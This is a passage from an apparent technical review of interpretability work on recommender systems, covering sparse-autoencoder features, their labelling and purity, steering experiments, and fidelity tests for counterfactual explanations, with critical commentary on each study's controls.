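|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, six shopping interests | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.39 |
| Purchases, two life events | 5.30 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 2.13 |
| MovieLens 1M, SASRec | 2.53 | 2.16 | 1.99 | 1.64 |
| MovieLens 1M, BERT4Rec | 2.38 | 2.41 | 2.08 | 1.64 |

The purchases came from 5,027 American shoppers. SVD compressed each shopper's category counts to 128 numbers, an embedding close to what the derivation assumes. The SAE's lift was higher than that of K-means, ICA and PCA, and the differences were statistically significant. But some of this lead depended on how the features were labeled. When Llama 3.3 70B, instead of Claude, named the features of one trained SAE, the SAE's lead over ICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. Repeating only the step that picks relevant features could change lift by up to 0.09.

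On MovieLens, the SAE and K-means were statistically tied, including on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right person ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The SAE had better coverage, giving a non-zero score to 98% of the right people, compared with 81% to 85% for K-means. But coverage alone is easy to achieve. The text comparison reaches 100% because it scores everybody.

A better argument for the SAE is that its features overlap less. Its directions were nearly perpendicular on average, while K-means centres had a mean cosine of 0.29 on SASRec. The five features most typical of *Jurassic Park* viewers were all versions of comedy with K-means, but thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction with the SAE.

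The film test also has noisy answers. A user counts as a fan if they have rated at least three films whose titles contain a name from a list. The list for Japanese samurai cinema includes *Ran*, so someone who rated *A Clockwork Orange*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Young Frankenstein* would count as a samurai fan, because all three titles contain the letters "ran". This probably explains why 1,724 of the 6,040 users qualified, compared with 47 for the French New Wave.

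Some features tracked how much people watched instead of what they liked. Kozaczuk and colleagues found them by comparing the users who activated each feature most strongly with users who didn't activate it but had seen similar numbers of films. If the two groups watched the same genres and eras, they relabelled the feature as heavy viewing. The same check would have caught the popularity factor mislabelled "action" in the earlier example.

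### Naming a thousand features

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents RecSAE, an early attempt to apply SAEs to many kinds of recommender. RecSAE rewrites 64-number user vectors as 1,024 features, of which only the eight strongest can be active at once. The paper tests it on four datasets and four models, including matrix factorization and SASRec.

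Their labelling takes three steps:

1. Take the ten cases on which a feature is most active and set five of them aside at random.
2. Show the other five to a language model, Llama-3-8B, and ask what the feature detects.
3. Give the model this description and ask it to predict the feature's activation on the five reserved cases and on five inactive ones. The share it gets right is the label's confidence score.

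Testing labels on new cases is better than reading the top of a list, but ten cases are very few. The researchers counted a label as verified at a score of 0.8, which someone guessing by coin toss would reach about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also labelled the 64 raw coordinates for comparison. On Amazon groceries, SASRec's coordinates produced 10 verified concepts and its SAE features produced 157, but the SAE had 16 times as many features to label. In both cases, 15.6% of the distinct concepts were verified, so the larger dictionary gave more good labels without making a typical label better. The evidence for the SAE is stronger with the graph-based model LightGCN, where the share rose from 3% to 13%. The SAE results for MovieLens and Last.fm are identical for two of the four models, which suggests a copying error and makes the comparison harder on those datasets.

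Three experts rated how well 100 labels fitted the items behind them, averaging 3.89 out of 4. All the labels had already scored above 0.8, and the experts were shown no deliberately wrong labels. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair, at about 0.35 where 1 is perfect, although this statistic tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the top mark.

Labels can also come from people. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to tags written by MovieLens users. They fed each film through the model separately, recorded which features it activated, and combined this with how often users had given the film each tag. The tags with the most distinctive activations were mostly names of people and characters, such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond". "Boring" was among the least distinctive, perhaps because films tagged "boring" have little else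 in common.

All these features are learned from behaviour and labelled afterwards. *SAERec* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an SAE on the text of reviews and product descriptions, so we can learn little from its readable features about what behavioural embeddings contain.

### Keeping the recommender's predictions

An SAE can reproduce a vector fairly accurately and still change the recommendations. If a film's vector is (1, 1) and a user's is (3, 0.1), an error of 0.2 in the film's first number changes the score by 0.6, while the same error in the second changes it by 0.02. The squared error on the film's vector is 0.04 in both cases.

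Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a loss for the predictions:

α ‖e − ê‖² + β · average of (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalty

The first term compares an embedding e with its reconstruction ê. The second compares the recommender's original score ŷ for a user and an item with the score ỹ that the recommender calculates from the reconstructed vectors. Training adjusts only the SAE, not the recommender. Unlike the first term, the second doesn't depend on which of the equivalent versions of the embeddings one starts from.

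When β was zero, each user's top 30 recommendations changed a lot after reconstruction. Raising β brought them closer to the original list, but the gains levelled off and the features became less sparse. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most active items are to one another, was highest at intermediate values of β, so the SAE that best preserved the recommendations did not have the most coherent features.

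That score doesn't measure meaning either. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* calculates the score from the cosines between item embeddings. One feature in the paper had a clear label for women's clothing but the lowest score of all 50, because its items belonged to one category but were spread widely through the embedding space.

Other studies confirm that reconstruction can reduce a recommender's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues put reconstructed vectors back into SASRec, its NDCG@10 on Last.fm fell by 24%, from 0.158 to 0.121. Spišák and colleagues trained 288 SAEs and found that the effect depends on the recommender. For ELSA, a linear autoencoder that relies on angles, 32 active features preserved 95% of the original recall, or 97% when the loss measured angles instead of distances. Mult-VAE was much harder to reconstruct, and the angle-based loss made the results worse. Spišák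 and colleagues call the earlier conclusions about using SAEs in any recommender over-optimistic.

### Purity and how common a genre is

Arviv and colleagues trained their SAEs on matrix factorization and on NCF, which replaces the dot product with a small neural network. GPT-4.5 named each feature based on the items that activated it most. A feature's purity is the share of these items that the dataset lists under the named genre. The table also gives the approximate share of all MovieLens 1M films in each genre.

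| Genre | Share of all films | Matrix factorization, top 10 | Matrix factorization, top 50 | NCF, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 41% | 100% | 98% | 65% |
| Comedy | 31% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Action | 13% | 90% | 60% | none found |
| Horror | 9% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Science fiction | 7% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Crime | 5% | 80% | 52% | 48% |
| Animation | 3% | 40% | 48% | 76% |

A feature's purity means little unless we also know the genre's share of all films. NCF's drama feature is 65% pure and its crime feature 48%. A random selection of films would be 41% drama, so the drama feature improves on chance by a factor of 1.6, compared with about nine for crime. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, many features received labels like "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which would be almost perfectly pure in a fashion catalogue because they fit nearly every item. Wang and colleagues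 did report how often concepts appeared overall. On average, a concept appeared in the top recommendation 1.6% of the time for matrix factorization and 4.3% for SASRec, and far more often when its feature was active.

Most of Arviv and colleagues' scores are well above chance, and the horror result is impressive for a model that never received genre labels. But 50 films are only about a seventh of the horror films in the catalogue, so purity doesn't show whether the feature responds to the rest. Each feature's name also came from the films that activate it most, so the top-10 scores partly test the name on the same films used to choose it.

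A feature's name can describe another feature better. The matrix factorization model has an "action" feature with 60% purity and a "90's action" feature with 94%. If films have to match both the decade and the genre to count toward the second figure, at least 94% of that feature's films are action films, which makes it a better action feature than the one named "action".

The SAEs also found a popularity feature in both models. On MovieLens, the ten films that activated it most ranked on average in the top 4.4% by popularity for matrix factorization and the top 1.0% for NCF. Isolating popularity is useful, but the genre features may still partly reflect it. Testing this would require measuring their purity separately among well-known and obscure films.

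The purity table has no rows for raw coordinates or random directions, so it doesn't show how much the SAE contributed. A raw coordinate might already have mostly horror films at one end. The SAE also has only 22 features for a 20-number embedding on MovieLens, and 70 for a 100-number embedding on Last.fm, so these results can't show that extra features separate concepts that single coordinates mix. The SAE may have found something close to a good rotation, which varimax could also provide. Adding the 20 raw coordinates, their varimax rotation and 22 random directions to the table would show how much of the 100% for horror is due to the SAE.

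## Changing a factor to test what it does

The 50 films that most activated one of Arviv and colleagues' features were all horror films. This correlation doesn't show how the feature affects recommendations. Researchers can test that with an intervention, in which they set a factor or feature to a chosen value, keep everything else the same and record how the output changes. If "horror" is the right name, turning the feature up for a user should raise horror films in the list, turning it down should lower them, and other films should move much less.

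The two main interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which shows how much the current recommendations depend on it. Steering sets the feature to any value the researcher chooses, including values that no real user or film would produce, which shows what effects the feature can have. A feature may have an effect in one test but not in the other.

### Moving one item

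In a dot-product model, we can work out the result of steering without an experiment. If we move an item's vector q by an amount a along a direction d, user p's new score is

p · (q + a d) = p · q + a (p · d)

Moving an item along d raises its score for every user whose vector has a positive dot product with d and lowers it for every user whose dot product is negative. This is true even if d has no meaning. In the toy example from the first section, Ana is at (1.0, 0.5), and her score is 0 for film C and 1.4 for film A. The arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 1.0 with Ana's vector, so moving film C by 1.5 along it raises her score for the film to 1.5 and puts it at the top of her list.

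The same holds for longer lists. If an item scores s and the thirtieth item on a user's list scores t, the item enters the top thirty once a exceeds (t − s) / (p · d). As long as p · d is positive, some value of a will be large enough.

This matters for the best-known demonstration by Arviv and colleagues, who raised a genre-aligned feature in Bob Dylan's vector in a matrix factorization model of Last.fm listening. Dylan then rose into the top thirty for people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music and had shown no affinity for him. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, raising a feature by an amount *a* adds *a* times its dictionary direction to Dylan's vector, as in the formula.

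The experiment therefore shows that these listeners' vectors point partly in the same direction as the feature. It doesn't show that the feature means "metal", since many meaningless directions would also have gotten Dylan recommended to metal fans. Dylan's steady climb adds no evidence, because each score is a straight-line function of a.

Knowing who else started seeing Dylan would tell us more. If one feature promoted him to all three audiences, "metal" is too narrow a name for it. If each audience had its own feature, we would need to know how changing the metal feature affected his rank among electronic listeners. Arviv and colleagues call their interventions preliminary, but they do show that a service can promote an artist to a chosen audience without retraining the model.

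### Comparisons that would test the name

A better test asks whether the feature moves metal fans more than other listeners, and more than other directions of the same length would. Let m₁ be the average vector of metal fans and m₀ the average vector of everyone else. The gap between the two groups' average score changes is

a d · (m₁ − m₀)

Among directions of length 1, this gap is largest when d points the same way as m₁ − m₀. Anyone with a list of metal fans can calculate that direction without an SAE. A feature with direction d achieves a fraction of the maximum gap equal to the cosine between d and m₁ − m₀.

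Suppose the average metal fan is at (1.0, 0.8) and the average other listener at (0.4, 0). Moving Dylan by 1 in four different directions gives these results:

| Direction | Metal fans | Other listeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between group means (0.6, 0.8) | +1.24 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| "Metal" feature (0.8, 0.6) | +1.28 | +0.32 | 0.96 |
| Raw factor 1 (1, 0) | +1.00 | +0.40 | 0.60 |
| Random direction (0.96, −0.28) | +0.74 | +0.38 | 0.35 |

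All four promote Dylan to metal fans, and only the last column distinguishes a good name from a poor one. The table includes the raw factor to show whether the SAE was needed.

Random directions reach a smaller share of the maximum gap in longer vectors. In the Last.fm model, whose vectors have 100 numbers, a random direction typically reaches about a tenth of the maximum, and half of all random directions push the wrong way. But a researcher with 70 features picks the one that fits best, and the best of 70 random directions would reach nearly a quarter of the maximum. A fair control therefore needs as many random directions as there are features. This control matters because *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* cites evidence that SAEs with random, frozen dictionaries can match fully trained ones on language models.

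Finally, we check whether anything changed that should have stayed the same. Changing an item's value on the factor can shift its rank among other audiences, and changing a user's value can alter every item's score for that user.

Arviv and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, raw coordinates or group means, so the Dylan experiment adds little support for the feature's name.

### Moving users in a dot-product model

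They also moved users, raising a children's feature for people under 18 and lowering a horror feature for sensitive viewers. Moving a user along d changes the score of item i by a (qᵢ · d), so the name now has to predict which films rise. That looks like a stricter test, but in matrix factorization it can be circular. Their SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, so a film's activation is

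f = ReLU(d · q + b)

The films with the largest d · q activate the feature most, and their scores also rise most when the user's vector moves along d. Since the feature's name was based on these films, the test is almost certain to pass. It could fail in NCF, Arviv and colleagues' other recommender, where a neural network computes the score from the vectors.

*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* reports a causal test on a matrix factorization of Amazon fashion purchases. Six of the sparse autoencoder's 50 features were most active on women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. These six activations were multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.5 for 50 randomly chosen users, and the users' top 50 products were compared.

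| | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with original list | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 31% | 100% | 0 |
| Features × 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% | 1.1 |
| Features × 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% | 1.2 |

In a list of 50 products, one percentage point is half a product. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but multiplying by 1.5 and by 0.5 moves a user's vector by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the two results are nearly a single observation. Six randomly chosen features would have had a fair chance of producing the same pattern, and the study did not test any.

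Scaling the features by larger factors, from 2 to 16, gradually raised the share of women's products. We would expect a steady trend from a push in any fixed direction, so this is weak evidence that the labels are right. The changes within the lists are more informative. Turning the features down made bras, lingerie and flats rarer and athletic wear and jeans more common, which fits the labels. The features probably affect which women's products people see, but we don't know whether they affect the balance between women's and men's products more than other features do. The effect may have been so small partly because the SAE was trained only on product vectors, while the intervention changed users' representations.

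### Steering transformers

In a transformer, a change to an early layer passes through the later layers before it reaches the scores, so a single dot product no longer settles the outcome. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tested this on BERT4Rec and on GPTRec, a close relative of SASRec. Both had three layers and 64-number vectors, and learned from MovieLens-20M without any genre labels. The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of the first layer, then matched each genre with the feature that correlated with it most. These are some of the results for GPTRec:

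| Genre | Correlation with best feature | Share of the genre on which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 89% |
| Science fiction | 0.64 | 87% |
| Comedy | 0.44 | 55% |
| Western | 0.44 | 58% |
| Drama | 0.32 | 37% |
| Crime | 0.29 | 34% |

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for half of the variance and one of 0.29 for about 8%, so "horror" is a fair description of its feature but "crime" is not. Broad genres generally had lower correlations, perhaps because each feature covers only part of them. The average correlation across all genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best raw coordinates. But the researchers could choose from 2,048 features and only 64 coordinates, and they did not check how well the best of 2,048 random directions would correlate with each genre.

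Replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction lowered NDCG@10 only from 0.100 to 0.098. But that SAE had an average of 102 features active at once, more than the 64 numbers in the output it was reconstructing. The score was 0.095 with 29 active features and 0.087 with nine, so a description short enough for someone to read loses noticeably more accuracy.

Klenitskiy and colleagues tested steering with features for action, children's films, fantasy, science fiction and westerns. They set one feature at a time to values between −10 and 10 and produced a top-ten list for every test user. In GPTRec, each genre's share of the lists rose steadily, from almost nothing at strongly negative values to very high levels at strongly positive ones. The side effects mostly made sense. The children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime, the fantasy feature also raised adventure films,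 and the western feature raised only westerns.

Klenitskiy and colleagues did not steer with random directions or raw coordinates, but the five features partly serve as controls for one another. A push that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise the genre matching each feature. Strong pushes did disrupt the model. Below a strength of 2, accuracy and the variety of films recommended usually fell by less than 10%, but above 5, which is already higher than most values in real data, the losses could be large.

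One of their examples shows the difference between ablation and steering. A user's recommendations were originally all science fiction films. Ablating the science fiction feature by setting it to zero removed only some of these films, so other parts of the vector must also have contributed to those recommendations. Steering the feature to −2, a value the SAE's encoder can never produce, removed the rest.

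The researchers also steered with linear probes trained on the genre labels, a method similar to using the difference between group means. The probes correlated with genres much better than the features did, at about 0.7 on average, but steering with them had about the same effect as steering with the features for science fiction, action and fantasy. The probes did better on children's films and worse on westerns. A service with genre labels can therefore steer without an SAE, and a direction's correlation with a genre poorly predicts how well it steers.

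In BERT4Rec, the feature that best matched westerns had a correlation of only 0.16 with the genre. Increasing the feature's activation added many more war films to the recommendations but hardly changed the number of westerns. Klenitskiy and colleagues concluded that it was really a war feature and that the SAE had learned no useful feature for westerns. Because the test can expose a wrong label, as it did here, its successes with the other four genres are stronger evidence that those labels are right.

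### A study with random features

*From Insight to Intervention* did include random controls. Its method, PopSteer, uses artificial users to look for popularity features in SASRec. Half have histories of 50 items drawn only from the most popular tenth of the catalogue, and half have histories drawn only from the least popular tenth. PopSteer measures how much each feature's average activation differs between the two groups, relative to its usual spread. For real users, it then lowers the activations of features associated with popular items and raises those of features associated with unpopular ones.

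The study compared this with making the same changes to randomly chosen features and with adding random noise to the features PopSteer had selected. The table shows the share of catalogue items recommended to at least five users, at the middle of three thresholds for selecting features.

| Dataset | Selected features | Random features | Noise on selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 57% | 48% | 47% |
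| BeerAdvocate | 29% | 24% | 21% |
| Yelp | 36% | 34% | 34% |

On the film and beer data, the choice of features and the direction of the change clearly matter. On Yelp, PopSteer's advantage is small, and at the strictest threshold random features did slightly better (34.5% against 34.1%). The paper still describes PopSteer as consistently superior.

A second test supports the labels on all three datasets. Lowering the features for popular items spread recommendations more evenly across the catalogue, while lowering the features for unpopular items spread them less evenly. A general disturbance would not explain these opposite effects.

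### Steering autoencoders

Spišák and colleagues tried steering on ELSA and Mult-VAE, and first had to decide which feature to turn up for each tag. They compared two rules, both based on how strongly films with the tag activate each feature. The first picks the feature whose activity is most specific to the tag, but that feature may respond to only some of the tag's films. The second picks the feature most representative of the tag, but this may be the same feature for many tags. Even under the first rule, one feature was the best match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi", probably because the first *Star Wars* film had so many tags, including these three.

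To steer, they scaled a user's activations to add up to one and mixed in the chosen feature:

new activations = (1 − α) × old activations + α × chosen feature

With α = 0.15, the chosen feature gets an extra 15% of the total and the other features keep their proportions. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, turning up "love story" added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, so the results combined the request with the user's own taste.

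For the main test, the researchers found the tag that most distinguished each user's held-back films from the rest of that user's history. They then steered the recommendations towards that tag and measured how many films with the tag appeared and how relevant the list remained. This reasonably imitates a user who knows what they are in the mood for. But they chose the tag using the films the system has to predict, so the list is more likely to stay relevant than it would be with an arbitrary tag.

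In ELSA, mild steering (α = 0.1) worked under both rules. Representative features gave the better balance between relevance and the number of films with the tag, while unique features could promote only a fraction of those films. In Mult-VAE, steering with representative features "completely failed" because too many tags shared the same features. Unique features partly solved this, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

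Someone who looked only at the activations might have wrongly expected Mult-VAE to be easier to steer than ELSA, because it scored higher on one measure of how narrowly tags and features matched.

Based on this failure and Mult-VAE's poor reconstruction, Spišák and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues were over-optimistic in claiming that one SAE framework can interpret many kinds of recommender and also adjust their behaviour. They say the version of the paper they read tested only SASRec and mentioned steering only briefly. The revised version covers several kinds of model, which answers the first complaint. It doesn't change the finding that an SAE can produce selective features in a recommender and still fail to steer it.

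Spišák and colleagues did not test randomly chosen features or the average vector of each tag's films, so we don't know how much of ELSA's success required an SAE. Mult-VAE's failure does show that turning up an arbitrary feature is not enough.

### Features that steer but never respond

A feature can steer a property successfully even if it is wrongly named. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small artificial network whose true properties were known, then checked every SAE feature that matched one of them with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched features were never active when their property was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. Ablating such a feature had no effect on the property, but some of them could still steer it precisely.

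This happens when a network stores two properties in opposite directions. Suppose a recommender puts horror films at (1, 0) and children's films at (−1, 0), and an SAE has a feature with the direction (−1, 0). The feature is active on children's films and never on horror films. A comparison that ignores signs would still match it to horror, and pushing its activation below zero would make the recommender suggest horror films.

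The network was artificial, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how common the problem is in recommenders. But researchers also use negative activations in recommenders, as Klenitskiy and colleagues did to remove science fiction. Before calling a feature "horror", one should therefore also check that it is active for people who watch horror films and that setting it to zero gives them fewer horror recommendations.

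## Explaining one recommendation from the user's history

Even a correct name for factor 17 doesn't explain why *Alien* is at the top of someone's recommendations. The familiar explanation, "because you watched *Halloween*", refers to the person's own history and needs no factor names. But it can be false, because a service could produce it by finding the film in the history that most resembles *Alien*, even if *Halloween* had no effect on the score.

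Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the common practice of training a system to write explanations by imitating customers' reviews. A review records a customer's opinion of a product, so the resulting explanation can be fluent and convincing without reflecting why the recommender chose that product.

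### An exact answer for least-squares factorization

In the television recommender of Hu and colleagues, each score splits exactly into contributions from the programmes a household has watched. Once training has fixed the item vectors, the best vector for household u has a formula:

pᵤ = Wᵤ Σⱼ cᵤⱼ qⱼ, where Wᵤ = (Σₖ cᵤₖ qₖqₖᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The sum over j covers the programmes the household watched, and cᵤⱼ is the confidence that grows with viewing. The sum over k covers the whole catalogue, including unwatched programmes, which have a confidence of 1. Taking the dot product with the vector of a recommended programme i gives

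score for i = Σⱼ cᵤⱼ (qᵢ · Wᵤqⱼ)

Each watched programme has one term in this sum. The term's size depends on how much the household watched the programme and on how similar the programme is to i, with Wᵤ adjusting the similarity for each household.

The terms don't depend on the choice of axes, so nobody has to name a factor. If a rotation A replaces every item vector q with Aq, then Wᵤ becomes AWᵤAᵀ, and the rotations cancel in qᵢ · Wᵤqⱼ just as they do in the predicted scores.

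Hu and colleagues give three examples from one household. The five programmes that contributed most to the score for *Spider-Man* were the *Batman* and *Superman* series, *Pinky and the Brain*, *Power Rangers* and *The Legend of Tarzan*, which together made up 40% of it. For a dance contest and a medical documentary, the top five made up 36% and 35%. Each contribution is exact, but a list of the top five leaves out most of the score in all three examples.

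### Contributions and deletions

"Because you watched *Batman*" also suggests that the recommendation would have been different without *Batman*. A contribution doesn't show this, because Wᵤ also depends on the history.

Suppose a model has one factor and a catalogue of three programmes. A household has watched two of them, and the system recommends the third. All three have the value 1 on the factor, the watched programmes have a confidence of 4 and the third has a confidence of 1, and λ is 1. Then Wᵤ is 1/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.1, and each watched programme contributes 0.4 to a score of 0.8. If the household had watched only one programme, the other's confidence would be 1, Wᵤ would be 1/7 and the score would be 4/7, or 0.57. Deleting a programme that contributed 0.40 therefore lowers the score by only 0.23, because the remaining programme's contribution rises from 0.40 to 0.57.

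*Exploring explanations for matrix factorization recommender systems (Position Paper)* (Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi, 2017) proposes separate measures of how much each past rating contributes to a recommendation and how much changing that rating would affect the recommendation.

The example also keeps the item vectors fixed. If the household had never watched *Batman*, training would have produced slightly different vectors for everything. Yao, Wang and Li (2022) point out in *Learning to Counterfactually Explain Recommendations* that finding the real effect of removing items from a user's history means retraining the model repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. They train a second model to predict the effect instead. Most other researchers keep the trained recommender as it is and delete items only from its input. This shows what the existing model would recommend to someone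 with a shorter history, which can differ slightly from what a retrained model would recommend.

### Approximations for neural recommenders

A neural recommender's score is generally not a sum of contributions from past items, so there is no single correct way to divide the score among those items. Researchers have tried several approximations.

**Local surrogates.** LIME-RS makes many altered copies of a user's history and records the recommender's score for the target item on each. It then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the real history. It treats each film's coefficient as that film's importance to the recommendation. The formula may be accurate only for small changes to this history.

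**Shapley values.** A film's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins the history, over all possible orders of adding the films one at a time. In the television example, whichever programme comes first adds 0.57 and the other adds 0.23, so each gets 0.40. The number of combinations doubles with every film, which makes the exact calculation impractical for long histories. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) groups each history into ten clusters and calculates one value per cluster, but this can't separate the effects of films within a cluster.

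**Counterfactual search.** *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of past interactions whose removal changes the recommendation. PRINCE searches for the smallest such set in a recommender that ranks items by random walks along the links between users and items. PRINCE's algorithm runs in polynomial time, according to *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), so it doesn't have to try every combination. ACCENT extends the idea to neural recommenders. It uses influence functions to estimate how a prediction would change if one record were missing from the training data, and adds items to the set while checking the gap between scores.

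**Learned explainers.** *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024) introduced LXR, which trains a second network to explain the first. This network receives a history x and a target item, and gives each past item a weight between 0 and 1. Varasteh and colleagues, who build on LXR, train with terms of this form:

−log f(x ⊙ m) + log f(x ⊙ (1 − m)) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

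Here m is the list of weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and f is the recommender's score for the target. The first term favours weights that keep the score high when only the important items remain. The second favours weights that make the score fall when those items are removed, and the third favours short explanations. The recommender stays fixed.

**Path integration.** Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, present SPINRec, which compares a user's history x with a baseline history z. It moves from z to x in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the score is to each item along the way:

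mᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂rᵢ dt, at r = z + t(x − z)

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(z), the difference between the user's score and the baseline user's score. Suppose the score is x₁x₂, so it is 1 only if the user has watched both films. For a user who has watched both, each film contributes 0.5 if the baseline user has an empty history. If the baseline user has already watched film 2, film 1 contributes 1 and film 2 contributes 0. Both answers are correct because they compare the user with different baseline users.

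The usual baseline is an empty history. A film the user hasn't watched is then zero at both ends of the path, so its contribution is always zero, even though a recommender can use its absence as evidence. SPINRec instead uses the histories of randomly chosen real users as baselines. It calculates one set of contributions per baseline and keeps the set that does best on a fidelity measure. In a test on one recommender, the gains levelled off at around ten baselines.

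### Scoring fidelity by removing items

To test an explanation's fidelity, researchers usually remove the items it ranks highest from the user's history and run the recommender again. If those items produced the recommendation, the recommended item should fall down the list. Researchers can also keep only those items, in which case the recommended item's score should stay high.

Suppose *Alien* is first on a list with a score of 0.80, and two explanations each name two films. Without the films in explanation A, *Alien* scores 0.40 and falls to 12th place. With only those two films, it scores 0.60. For explanation B, the figures are 0.72, third place and 0.24. Barkan and colleagues use four measures:

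| Measure | Calculation | A | B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS@10 | 1 if the target is still in the top ten after removal, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Lower |
| DEL | Score after removal ÷ original score | 0.50 | 0.90 | Lower |
| CDCG | 1 / log₂(1 + rank after removal) | 0.27 | 0.50 | Lower |
| INS | Score with only the named films ÷ original score | 0.75 | 0.30 | Higher |

Explanation A has higher fidelity on all four. None of them measures whether people would find it convincing.

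Earlier versions of this test removed a history step by step, often a tenth at a time, and averaged the results. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, found three defects in it:

- It mixes items that support a recommendation with items that count against it. Removing a film that was holding *Alien* back moves *Alien* up, which can hide the effect of removing the films that supported it.
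- It averages over the whole history, although a useful explanation names only a few items.
- It removes a fixed percentage. A tenth is two films for someone who has watched 20 and 30 films for someone who has watched 300.

Their refined measures leave out the items that count against the recommendation and remove the same small number of top items for every user.

This makes a large difference to the results. The next table compares SPINRec with a simple method that lists the past films most similar to the target, regardless of how the recommender works. The figures, from MovieLens 1M, show how often the target stayed in the top five, so lower is better.

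| Recommender | Similar films, stepwise average | SPINRec, stepwise average | Similar films, four removed | SPINRec, four removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 65% | 41% | 95% | 91% |
| Variational autoencoder | 41% | 19% | 91% | 69% |
| NCF | 26% | 19% | 76% | 64% |

For matrix factorization, SPINRec's lead shrinks from 24 percentage points to about three when an explanation is short enough to read. Removing SPINRec's four films from the user's history still leaves the target in the top five for 91% of users. The methods may have missed better sets of four, but it is also likely that most of these recommendations depend on many films at once, as the *Spider-Man* example did.

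Barkan and colleagues report that SPINRec did better than nine other methods, including LXR and ACCENT. But SPINRec produces several candidate explanations and uses a fidelity measure to pick one, which gives it an advantage when methods are ranked by similar measures. Selecting this way is legitimate, since a service could do the same for every recommendation, but other methods could also generate ten candidates and keep the best. Barkan and colleagues also compare SPINRec with ordinary path integration, which does almost as well for matrix factorization and clearly worse for the autoencoder. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using real users as baselines and how much from choosing among candidates. Averaging the contributions over all the baselines, instead of picking one, would help to separate the two.

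### Whether a shortened history still makes sense

All these tests assume that the recommender's output is still meaningful when items are removed from the user's history. That is doubtful if the model learned from histories averaging about 95 films, as in MovieLens 1M, and the test gives it a history of two films.

If two films were the whole reason for a recommendation, keeping only those two should give an INS score of about 1. SPINRec's two films gave 0.80 for matrix factorization. For the autoencoder, they gave 3.63, so the model was far more confident with two films than with the full history. In an autoencoder like Mult-VAE, the probabilities of all items add up to one, and a narrow history may concentrate them on fewer films. A high INS score may therefore reflect the removal of the other films as much as the influence of the two that remain.

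Barkan and colleagues reject the empty history as a baseline partly because no realistic user has one. The same objection applies to their two-film histories and to the points along SPINRec's path, where a film's entry can be 0.5 even though the model was trained only on zeros and ones.

A simple control would be to remove the same number of randomly chosen films. If *Alien* falls just as far, its fall shows only the effect of a shorter history. Barkan and colleagues' comparison doesn't include random removals.

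Another remedy is to search for altered histories that real people might have. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) accounts for the likelihood of the altered history in its search and reports that the results can still be faithful to the model.

Varasteh and colleagues explain why one item ranks above another by finding items in the user's history whose removal reverses the order. In an example with an invented user, removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the history put *Braveheart* above *Alien*. Their best method for matrix factorization on MovieLens 1M reversed 80% of such pairs, but when it succeeded it had to remove 24 films on average.

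Many of the removed items were very popular. When Varasteh and colleagues excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of pairs they could explain fell from 81% to 56% on MovieLens and from 87% to 24% on Yahoo music data. An explanation that begins "If you had never watched *Star Wars* or *Titanic*" may describe the model's behaviour correctly, but it describes an unusual person, and the user learns little from it about their own taste.

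### Eleven methods on the same test

Papers on counterfactual explanations have used different data, recommenders and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran eleven methods under one protocol. Six came from research on recommenders, including LIME-RS, SHAP (which uses Shapley values), PRINCE, ACCENT and LXR. The other five came from research on graph neural networks, which compute vectors by passing information along a graph's links.

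Nguyen and colleagues explained recommendations for 500 random users from each of three datasets: Amazon fashion purchases, MovieLens 1M and Yahoo music. Three of the six recommenders take only the user's own history as input, and the other three use the whole graph of users and items. The researchers retuned every explanation method for the new tests and kept the recommenders fixed.

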